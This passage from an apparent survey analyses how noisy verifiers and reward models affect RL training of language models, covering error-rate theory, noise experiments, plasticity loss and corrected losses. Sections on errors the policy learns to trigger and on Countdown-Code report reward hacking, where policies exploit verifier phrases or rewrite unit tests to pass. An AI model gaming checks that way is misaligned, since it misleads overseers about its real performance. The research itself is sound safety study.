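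J = 1 − f − m

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e. Randomly flipping annotators' preference labels with probability e multiplies the preferences' distance from an even split by the same factor.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation σ. The subtraction leaves the difference J between the average rewards of right and wrong answers unchanged, and the division turns it into a difference in average advantage of J/σ. The verifier accepts a share q = (1 − m)(1 − p) + fp of all responses, so σ = √(q(1 − q)).

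To turn this into a speed, Rad and colleagues describe the policy by one adjustable number z, which makes wrong answers more likely as it rises. An average update lowers z by η · p(1 − p) · J/σ, where η is the learning rate. Each small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every term except J is positive, so the failure rate falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards 100% if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy changes only through random variation in sampling.

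With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the noisy speed by the perfect one gives

relative speed = J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ

This ratio equals the correlation between the rewards and true correctness across the policy's responses. It also applies to a reward model with graded scores, if J is the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers. So correlation with the gold reward matters here, as it did in the formulas for early gains in preference training.

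### An example with a mathematics reward model

AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model for mathematics. In tests that used artificially corrupted wrong answers, it accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Its J is therefore 1 − 0.020 − 0.392 = 0.588. If its errors were random, the equation would predict the following for a policy that starts with a failure rate of 50%:

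| Failure rate | Learning speed at that point, relative to a perfect verifier | Time to reach it, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | (start) |
| 10% | 0.35 | 2.1 times |
| 1% | 0.12 | 4.6 times |

Rad and colleagues also derive simpler formulas for late training. After t steps, the failure rate is about 4/(η²t²) with a perfect verifier and √(m(1 − m))/(ηJt) with one that sometimes rejects right answers. By these formulas, the failure rate reaches 1% after 20/η steps with the perfect verifier and 83/η steps with the imperfect one, about four times as long.

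The slowdown grows because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When a policy is nearly always right, a perfect verifier gives almost every response the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal from the rare failures. AceMath's false rejections keep the standard deviation near 0.5, so the signal gets no such boost.

J alone therefore doesn't determine the delay. If AceMath's two error rates were swapped, J would still be 0.588, but reaching a 1% failure rate would take only about 1.9 times as long as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The rule is exact when the two error rates are equal and the policy fails half the time, but it understates the delay late in training. (The paper prints the ratio of noisy to perfect speed as proportional to 1/J,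 although its own equation makes it proportional to J.)

The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so no phrase or format makes an error more likely.
- The policy already gives some right answers, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.
- Groups are large and steps are small, so the luck of sampling averages out.
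- Training uses no KL penalty, and learning one prompt doesn't affect another.

If the error rates change during training, J describes only the current direction. Rad and colleagues also extend the model to several kinds of right and wrong answers. The right method that was most common at the start crowds out the other right methods. The failure rate falls more slowly if the wrong answers are spread over many kinds, because each mistake is then too rare to receive a strong correction.

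### Random errors in coding and mathematics

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random and used no KL penalty. The policy solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it reached these scores:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
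|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a verifier only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, so the effective J may have fallen further. The experiment doesn't show that noisy runs eventually catch up, because the clean run was still well ahead when training stopped.

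At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their late-stage formulas, but those formulas predict the opposite, as the swapped AceMath rates illustrate. The full equation resolves the conflict, because in it the more harmful error depends on how often the policy already succeeds. At a failure rate of 87%, where this policy began, J/σ is 1.56 with false rejections only and 0.68 with false acceptances only, so the policy should learn about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections.

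Other models tolerated far more noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO, rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, and to 75.85% without noise. The noisy run achieved 95% of the clean run's gain, even though J was only 0.2. Perhaps the clean run levelled off early, which gave the noisy one time to catch up. The low starting score also suggests that part of the gain came from learning to format answers so that the checker could read them.

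In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions. That gives a J of 0.4, at which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the verifier's error rates.

The pattern of the errors matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. They compared flips that reversed every verdict for a whole group of responses with flips that hit responses or single tests separately. All the flips occurred at a rate of 10% and changed afresh each time a problem came up. The table gives the best average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems:

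| What flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All verdicts for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's verdicts for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All verdicts for single responses | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single verdicts | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If each group is reversed with probability e, the average update is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the clean one, so it keeps its direction when e is below one half. Flipping each reward separately at the same rate has the same effect on the average reward but not on the advantages, because GRPO normalises each group after the errors occur. If all eight responses to a problem pass, reversing the whole group leaves their rewards equal and causes no update. Separate errors often flip only some of the eight rewards, and GRPO then pushes the policy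 away from the correct responses that were marked wrong. This adds random movement that the large-group theory leaves out.

Most of these conditions had only one or two runs, so the ranking is tentative. Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips more thoroughly with Qwen3 8B, using three to six runs per noise rate. Late in training, the average loss was below one point up to 20% noise and 2.0 points at 30%, and it grew substantially from 40% onward. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, and Plesner and colleagues warn that the results don't set a general threshold.

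The choice of metric can also hide damage. At 40% noise, the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% in the clean run. With 16 attempts allowed, the two policies scored the same.

### When slower learning becomes a lower final score

A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps experiences slow learning as a loss. A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that, with such a penalty, GRPO settles at a strictly lower success rate when rewards are noisy, provided J is positive. In their model, which adds a small constant to stabilise σ, training settles where

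odds of success = starting odds × exp(J / (βσ))

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the final success rate. A smaller J reduces the exponent, so the penalty holds the policy closer to its starting point. For a policy that starts with a success rate of 50%, AceMath's error rates would have these effects:

| β | Final success rate, perfect verifier | Final success rate, AceMath's error rates |
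|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 65% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 76% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The penalty therefore matters only if it is strong relative to the normalised rewards. Rad and colleagues also find that the final failure rate depends on J when a KL penalty is used, so their claim that noise changes the speed of learning but not its outcome holds only without the penalty.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. These runs used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty, and did not clip large updates. Restoring the clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about six points, so the training setup contributed to the loss.

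El Mansouri and colleagues also estimated a reward model's error rates from labelled data and used them to correct the updates. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding compared with training on the same reward models without correction. In the simplest case, where the error rates are the same for every prompt and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, such a correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. That has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. Training without the correction but with those two settings adjusted would show how much of the improvement depends on knowing the error rates.

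### Wrong answers that don't change

Errors in an answer key persist from one epoch to the next, unlike simulated flips that change each time. Their effect depends on whether the policy ever gives the wrong answer that the key rewards. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. An active label rewards a mistake, while an inactive label gives every response zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from that problem.

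They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the policy was producing at the time. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8:

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
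| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive noise at 90% leaves only 80 useful problems, yet the model still gained over 11 points. Active noise at the same rate left it below its starting score. Between 30% and 70%, mathematics scores under the two kinds of noise differed by less than two points, although active noise lowered scores more on tests of other subjects.

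Yang and colleagues attribute the tolerance to skills that problems share. With half the labels wrong, the policy's most common answer at first became right more often on both correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Progress on the wrongly labelled problems later fell behind, so a short run may end before the harm appears. In their theory, correct answers keep gaining as long as correctly labelled problems help the others more than wrong labels directly harm them. If r is the share of wrong labels and each correct label helps a mislabelled problem half as much as that problem's own label harms it, the two effects are equal when 0.5(1 − r) = r, or r = 1/3.

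Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work underestimated this harm because some of its "wrong" labels were right. They rechecked a published set of supposedly incorrect answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and removed 16.4% of them. In some cases the original answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the software failed to recognise an equivalent form.

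Training the same model on the 12,769 remaining problems, all with wrong labels, gave scores 8.5 to 10 points below those from clean training. This was no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in a box. The gap on MATH-500 was nine points, whereas earlier researchers had reported a gap of under five with the unfiltered labels. If the two experiments are otherwise comparable, the correct labels hidden in the unfiltered set explain this difference of at least four points.

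Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. But the standard error on MATH-500 is about 1.8 points for a policy that solves 80% of the problems, so a loss of 1.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance.

The policy earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from clean ones, because the wrong labels were its own common mistakes. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 9% lower on average. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. A policy that concentrates its probability on common mistakes probably also becomes more overconfident, but entropy doesn't measure calibration. Computing expected calibration error (ECE) for the clean and noisy policies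 would test whether it does.

Replacing every label with a random whole number was worse still, and left scores 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Mathematics problems often have small whole-number answers, so some of the model's answers will match these labels by accident and be rewarded. GRPO's normalisation enlarges such rare rewards, and with no correct labels to provide a better signal, they may dominate training. Counting the accidental matches would show whether this explains the drop in scores.

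Errors made by human annotators also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7–12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This loss is moderate, given that 62% of the examples needed correction.

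*Checking the Checkers* reconciles the claims that an imperfect verifier is good enough and that noisy data is destructive by separating two kinds of error. Plesner and Lv and their colleagues studied random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that matched the policy's own mistakes. Preference training can produce both. Random label noise that a reward model averages out resembles the random flips. A mistake that the reward model has memorised resembles the wrong labels Zhu and Kang used if the policy tends to write the response that the reward model overrates.

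### Errors the policy learns to trigger

A high J at the start of training does not rule out a later collapse. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain phrase, and 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain that phrase. J is then 0.99. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every wrong answer, the verifier accepts them all and J falls to zero. Every response then earns full reward, so training no longer favours right answers over wrong ones.

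*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested errors of this kind by adding them to an accurate verifier on a relatively simple task. *Checking the Checkers* gives the results for arithmetic problems, where training without the added errors reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

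The size of the loss tracked the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger at the start. An unreliable trigger brings less reward. For example, suppose responses that use the trigger are always wrong and other responses are right 60% of the time. If the trigger always works, responses that use it earn 1 while the others average 0.6, so training favours the trigger. If it works half the time, they average only 0.5, so training discourages it. In the experiment, the policy likewise did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

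A policy can also learn a single trigger faster than correct reasoning, because the same trigger earns reward on every problem while right answers differ from one problem to the next. This is a particular risk with reward models because their errors are repeatable.

Systematic rejection can also change what the policy does. When one verifier rejected answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Random rejections mostly delayed learning, although a model from the OLMo family finished with lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts which of these outcomes occurs. However, these experiments used error patterns specified by hand, and a real verifier may have several interacting weaknesses.

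Language models used as verifiers have failed in similar ways without planted errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that accepted generic opening phrases as correct answers. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

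Average accuracy predicts such failures poorly. The survey reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a policy below its starting point. If a judge made each kind of error at a rate of 19%, J would be 0.62, and random errors at that rate would only slow learning. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each. The two verifiers differed in the number and kind of errors they made, so it's unclear which difference was responsible for the gap.

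Whether a policy finds an exploitable error also depends on the policy. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which researchers gave six models examples of exploits before reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models then exploited the reward heavily, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, did so little or not at all. Developers therefore can't assume a reward model that was safe for one policy will be safe for another.

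To detect exploitation, experimenters need to estimate J from the policy's own responses at several checkpoints. With AceMath's error rates, checking 200 right and 200 wrong answers would give a standard error of about 0.04. A steady fall in J during training would suggest that the policy is learning to produce answers that the verifier misjudges, even if the training reward is still rising.

### Gains from random rewards

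*Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though a reward that ignores correctness has a J of zero and so should produce no learning. A coin toss decided the reward for each response, whereas Zhu and Kang saw a collapse with fixed random answer keys. With the coin-toss rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

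Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO and PPO clip updates, which limits how much a token's probability can rise. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12% in one update, but a token at 90% can't reach its limit of 108% because probabilities stop at 100%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning through code, which helps Qwen on mathematics. Critics reply that this bias is too small to matter and point to gains in strong models from other families.

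The other explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. So training may have helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, although this wouldn't explain gains in models that hadn't seen the problems.

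The dispute affects much of the evidence on noise tolerance, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Experimenters can guard against the problem by testing a second model family, using problems newer than the model, and adding a run with coin-toss rewards. In the MATH-500 experiment, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained depended on the rewards being correct. A faulty reward that gained 25 points there would preserve 86% of the total gain, but only 47% of the part that depended on correct rewards.

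## Testing whether the damage carries into later training

Developers often train a policy again after RLHF, for example to teach it a new subject or tool. A policy trained on a faulty reward might then need more examples than one trained on a clean reward. When a network becomes worse at learning new material, researchers call this loss of plasticity, which is different from forgetting what it had already learned.

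A direct test would train policies on rewards of different quality, then give them identical clean training on a new task. A limited search found no such experiment. The available studies varied something other than reward quality, such as the length of earlier training, and their results are mixed.

### Continuing from an overoptimised policy

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on the policy's latest responses, train a new reward model and then train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with Pythia-410M as the policy and labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy overoptimised badly against the first reward model, and its gold score fell below zero at high KL divergence. Later reward models agreed better with the gold one, so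 the experiment gives some idea of whether a damaged policy can recover under a better reward.

Recovery depended on which model each round started from. When every round restarted from the original fine-tuned model, results improved from round to round. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous policy and the model that policy had started from worked better on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs still did not recover.

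Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy after prolonged training. But prolonged training could lower entropy even with a faultless reward, and the continued policies had trained for longer and moved further from the original model than the restarted ones. The reward models also differed, because each learned from responses written by the latest policy in its own series. A control policy that continued for four rounds on the gold reward would show how much of the failure came from faults in the learned reward. It would still test recovery on the same kind of task, not learning a new one.

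### Reinforcement learning after too much supervised fine-tuning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prolonged supervised fine-tuning more directly in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data (epochs), then applied the same GRPO training to both versions.

| Supervised fine-tuning | Token entropy | Mathematics before GRPO | Mathematics after GRPO | All tests before GRPO | All tests after GRPO |
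|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, then repaired | not given | 8.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The 32-epoch model started higher and finished lower, so a worse starting point can't explain its result. It put nearly all its probability on a single token at each step, which left GRPO with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Its gradients were larger during GRPO, yet its parameters moved less. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sharp parameter landscape, in which small changes to the parameters change the loss a lot. Another possible reason is that large gradients that keep changing direction produce little movement with an optimiser such as Adam.

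Their remedy, Rejuvenation, first sets every parameter halfway between its value in the base model and its value after 32 epochs. It then finds the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions and resets them to their base values. Averaging alone raised the final score across all tests from 14.9 to 17.0, and the reset added half a point. The repaired model had the largest gain in mathematics, 11.6 points, mainly because the repair had lowered its starting score. Its final mathematics score was about the same as the 2-epoch model's, so the size of a gain alone is a poor measure of plasticity.

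The mathematics scores are more informative than the overall averages, because the other three tests are multiple-choice and most scores on them were below chance. On ARC-Challenge, which usually offers four options, the repaired model's score rose from 2.6% to 26.2%. Much of that improvement may come from learning to give an answer that the software can read. The effect was smaller in a second experiment, where Qwen3-8B learned to use customer-service tools. The overtrained version finished 1.3 points behind on average but did better on one of the two tool-use tests.

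If low entropy causes the loss of plasticity, a reward fault that lowers entropy could cause it too. However, the known effect of such a fault on entropy is much smaller. Entropy was 87% lower after 32 epochs than after 2, whereas Zhu and Kang found that it fell by 9% when they trained on wrong answers.

### Longer pretraining and larger models

Very long pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same supervised fine-tuning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but 2–3% worse afterwards on several tests. The researchers did not see this reversal in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

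Because the OLMo checkpoints came from a single run, they also differed in their final learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by pretraining small models from scratch, then added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. This is direct evidence of the kind of sharpness that Liu and colleagues inferred. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Part of the damage is therefore the loss of old abilities when new training moves the parameters, so an experimenter should test those abilities as well as the new task.

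Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, varied training length and model size, from 5 million to 314 million parameters. Their models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which appeared nowhere else in training, and measured the area under its loss curve. A larger area means slower learning. They then discarded the copy so the test did not affect the main run.

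All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but larger models took longer to reach that point. For a model with P parameters (not counting those that represent its vocabulary), the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins is roughly

0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a one-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts the decline to begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is compatible with the OLMo-1B result, though that model is much larger than those used to fit the formula. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the languages also declined, so the decline doesn't require sudden changes of task.

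RLHF is far shorter than this. Even if every response were 1,000 tokens long, one pass through InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would produce only 31 million tokens. Length alone is therefore unlikely to reduce plasticity much in such a run, although 32 passes through a small dataset evidently can.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for warning signs inside the models, such as inactive units, large parameters and attention spread too widely or too narrowly. None reliably tracked the decline, so to find out whether a policy has lost plasticity, an experimenter has to train it on something new and measure how well it learns.

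The starting score cannot replace that test either. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with long pretraining, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results afterwards.

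One experiment comes closer to a reward fault because it varied the correctness of the earlier training material. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on reasoning that led to wrong answers, then applied reinforcement learning with correct rewards. On all six benchmarks, it scored lower than a model that had skipped the first stage. The final scores don't show whether it learned more slowly or started from a lower level.

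### Exploit habits that survive at a low rate

A policy may learn new tasks at the normal speed and still carry over bad behaviour from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, so a model can earn it by rewriting the test. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right.

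Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to exploit the test. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these turned out to be exploits. Only two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, went on to exploit the test heavily during reinforcement learning, peaking at 80–90% of responses.

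The exploits in the fine-tuning data caused the change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits and repeated the training, the model's exploit rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems legitimately. With three smaller models, they kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that were exploits. Exploitation started later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

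Before reinforcement learning began, the fine-tuned models almost never exploited the test, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the tendency. Reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour from only a few examples. If 1.2% of a policy's responses are exploits, about 9% of groups of eight responses contain at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, fewer than one group in 10,000 contains one.

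Good behaviour may carry over in the same way. Qwen2.5-3B exploited the task in about 60% of responses after reinforcement learning alone, but in only about 19% when it had first trained on solutions that were 95% honest. The two runs may differ in other respects, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Khalifa and colleagues varied the examples that the models imitated and kept the same loophole in the reward throughout. A policy that learned an exploit from a faulty reward model could plausibly carry it into later training too, but this would matter most if the later reward had a similar fault, because the exploit would earn nothing under a clean reward.

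### How easily later training undoes alignment

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a little further training can reverse the effects of fine-tuning. If the effects of a faulty reward are equally shallow, clean training should remove them quickly.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more desirable examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The lower final scores matter because a steep drop alone would not show that a model was more fragile, since a model that starts higher has further to fall.

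The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues explain this by treating training as data compression. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment. In their theory, a disturbance therefore shifts the model's fit to the alignment data much more than its fit to the pretraining data, and the model drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this account to individual training examples.

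These experiments varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning and did not train against a reward model, so they are weak evidence about RLHF. They also measured only what the models wrote, which doesn't show how easily the old behaviour could return. Khalifa and colleagues found almost no exploits in their models' responses just before reinforcement learning made exploits common.

### The missing experiment

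A test of lasting harm can begin like the controlled experiment described earlier, then measure learning on something new:

1. Train three reward models: one on clean gold labels, one on randomly flipped labels, and one on labels with the same number of errors, all favouring the longer response. Rescale their scores to a common spread.
2. Train policies from one starting model against each reward model, with several seeds, and save frequent checkpoints.
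3. Choose checkpoints that have the same KL divergence from the starting model and the same token entropy.
4. Give a copy of each chosen checkpoint, and of the starting model, identical clean training on a new task, with the same examples in the same order and a fresh optimiser.
5. Test the copies at regular intervals until their scores level off. Count the examples each needs to reach a set score, and check whether it has lost older abilities.

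The new task should have an exact answer key and be one that none of the policies can already do, such as translating an invented code. Each policy should train at several learning rates, because the best rate may differ between policies.

Matching on KL divergence is necessary because a noisy reward model can move the policy further from the starting model, as Zhang and colleagues found. Matching on entropy separates the effect of the reward's faults from the general effect of sharpening. However, a fault might slow later learning by lowering entropy, and matching would then hide the harm, so the experimenter should also compare the policies after equal numbers of training steps. If the policies trained with faulty reward models learn more slowly in that comparison but not in the matched one, the harm comes from lower entropy or greater distance from the starting model. Clean training that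 went equally far should then do the same harm.

The experimenter also has to tell slower learning from a lower starting score. Suppose a policy's score after n examples is

final score − (final score − starting score) × exp(−n / τ)

where a larger τ means slower learning. Four invented policies show the possible outcomes:

| Policy | Start | Final score | τ | Examples to reach 70% | Examples from 50% to 70% |
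|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward | 50% | 80% | 1,000 | 1,099 | 1,099 |
| Worse start only | 40% | 80% | 1,000 | 1,386 | 1,099 |
| Slower learning | 50% | 80% | 1,500 | 1,648 | 1,648 |
| Lower final score | 50% | 72% | 1,000 | 2,398 | 2,398 |

The policy with the worse start needs 26% more examples than the clean policy to reach 70%, but it uses all the extra examples to get from 40% to 50%. After that, it learns just as fast, so this result would show only a worse starting point. The harm would be lasting if policies trained on a faulty reward needed more examples than clean policies to cover the same range of scores, or levelled off lower, on several new tasks and across seeds. If only the policies trained on the biased reward showed this harm, the cause would be the direction of the errors rather than their number.

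The experiment needs enough seeds to detect a realistic difference. If the number of examples varies by 15% between seeds, about nine runs per reward model would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference.

Because clean training gives an exploit no reward, a final run should use the biased reward model again. The experimenter would count how many steps each policy takes to start writing needlessly long responses. If the policy that previously had this habit picks it up much sooner than the clean policy does, the habit survived the clean training, even if both policies learned the new task equally fast.

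## Choosing a repair and checking that it works

A repair can reveal the cause of a problem as well as fix it. If two training runs differ only in the reward model, and the repaired one produces a better policy, the change in the reward caused the improvement. But a repair may add something useful instead of removing the fault, as PPO-M did by training the reward model to penalise high confidence on poor responses. Experimenters can check for this by also applying the repair where the fault is absent. A repair that only removes the fault should make little difference there.

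### A loss that allows for random flips

The ordinary loss treats every label as correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, instead fit the preferences that would remain after random flips. If e is the flip rate and Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, their loss is

−log [(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e)

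If no labels flip, a is zero and the corrected loss is the same as the ordinary loss. If 90% of careful annotators prefer one response to another and 20% of labels flip, the ordinary loss fits a reward gap of 1.05, while the corrected loss recovers the true gap of 2.20.

The corrected loss also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Suppose the reward model scores the rejected response four points higher than the chosen one. The ordinary loss pushes the gap towards the label with a strength of 0.98, and the corrected loss with a strength of 0.05. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model is slower to correct its confident mistake.

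Wang and colleagues tested reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B with two human-labelled datasets. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the fine-tuned model's default response. The table averages the win rates over both models and datasets:

| Extra labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.0% | 78.3% | 2.3 points |
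| 20% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 4.4 points |
| 40% | 61.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 points |

The benefit grows with the number of flips, which supports the idea that the loss repairs the damage they cause. The small benefit without extra flips may come from errors already in the labels.

The evidence is weaker for a DPO version of the loss. It raised Llama's average win rate from 71.4% with DPO to 85.9%, but IPO, which has no correction for flips, reached 81.8%. Much of the improvement over DPO may therefore be unrelated to noise.

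The correction needs no new labels, only a search for a good value of a. Wang and colleagues prove that setting a too high does no harm, but they assume that careful annotators would always agree. Suppose instead that 70% of careful annotators prefer one response and no labels flip. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the fitted gap is 1.61 instead of 0.85. The two responses are still ranked correctly, but the policy will move further than it should.

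The experiments did not measure calibration, and the correction could make it worse. In the earlier sharpening example, the correction would raise the policy's confidence from 81% back to 93% without making the policy more accurate.

Symmetric losses don't require an estimate of the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ). With a flip rate of e, the expected loss is

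(1 − e) · ℓ(Δ) + e · ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2e) · ℓ(Δ) + e · K

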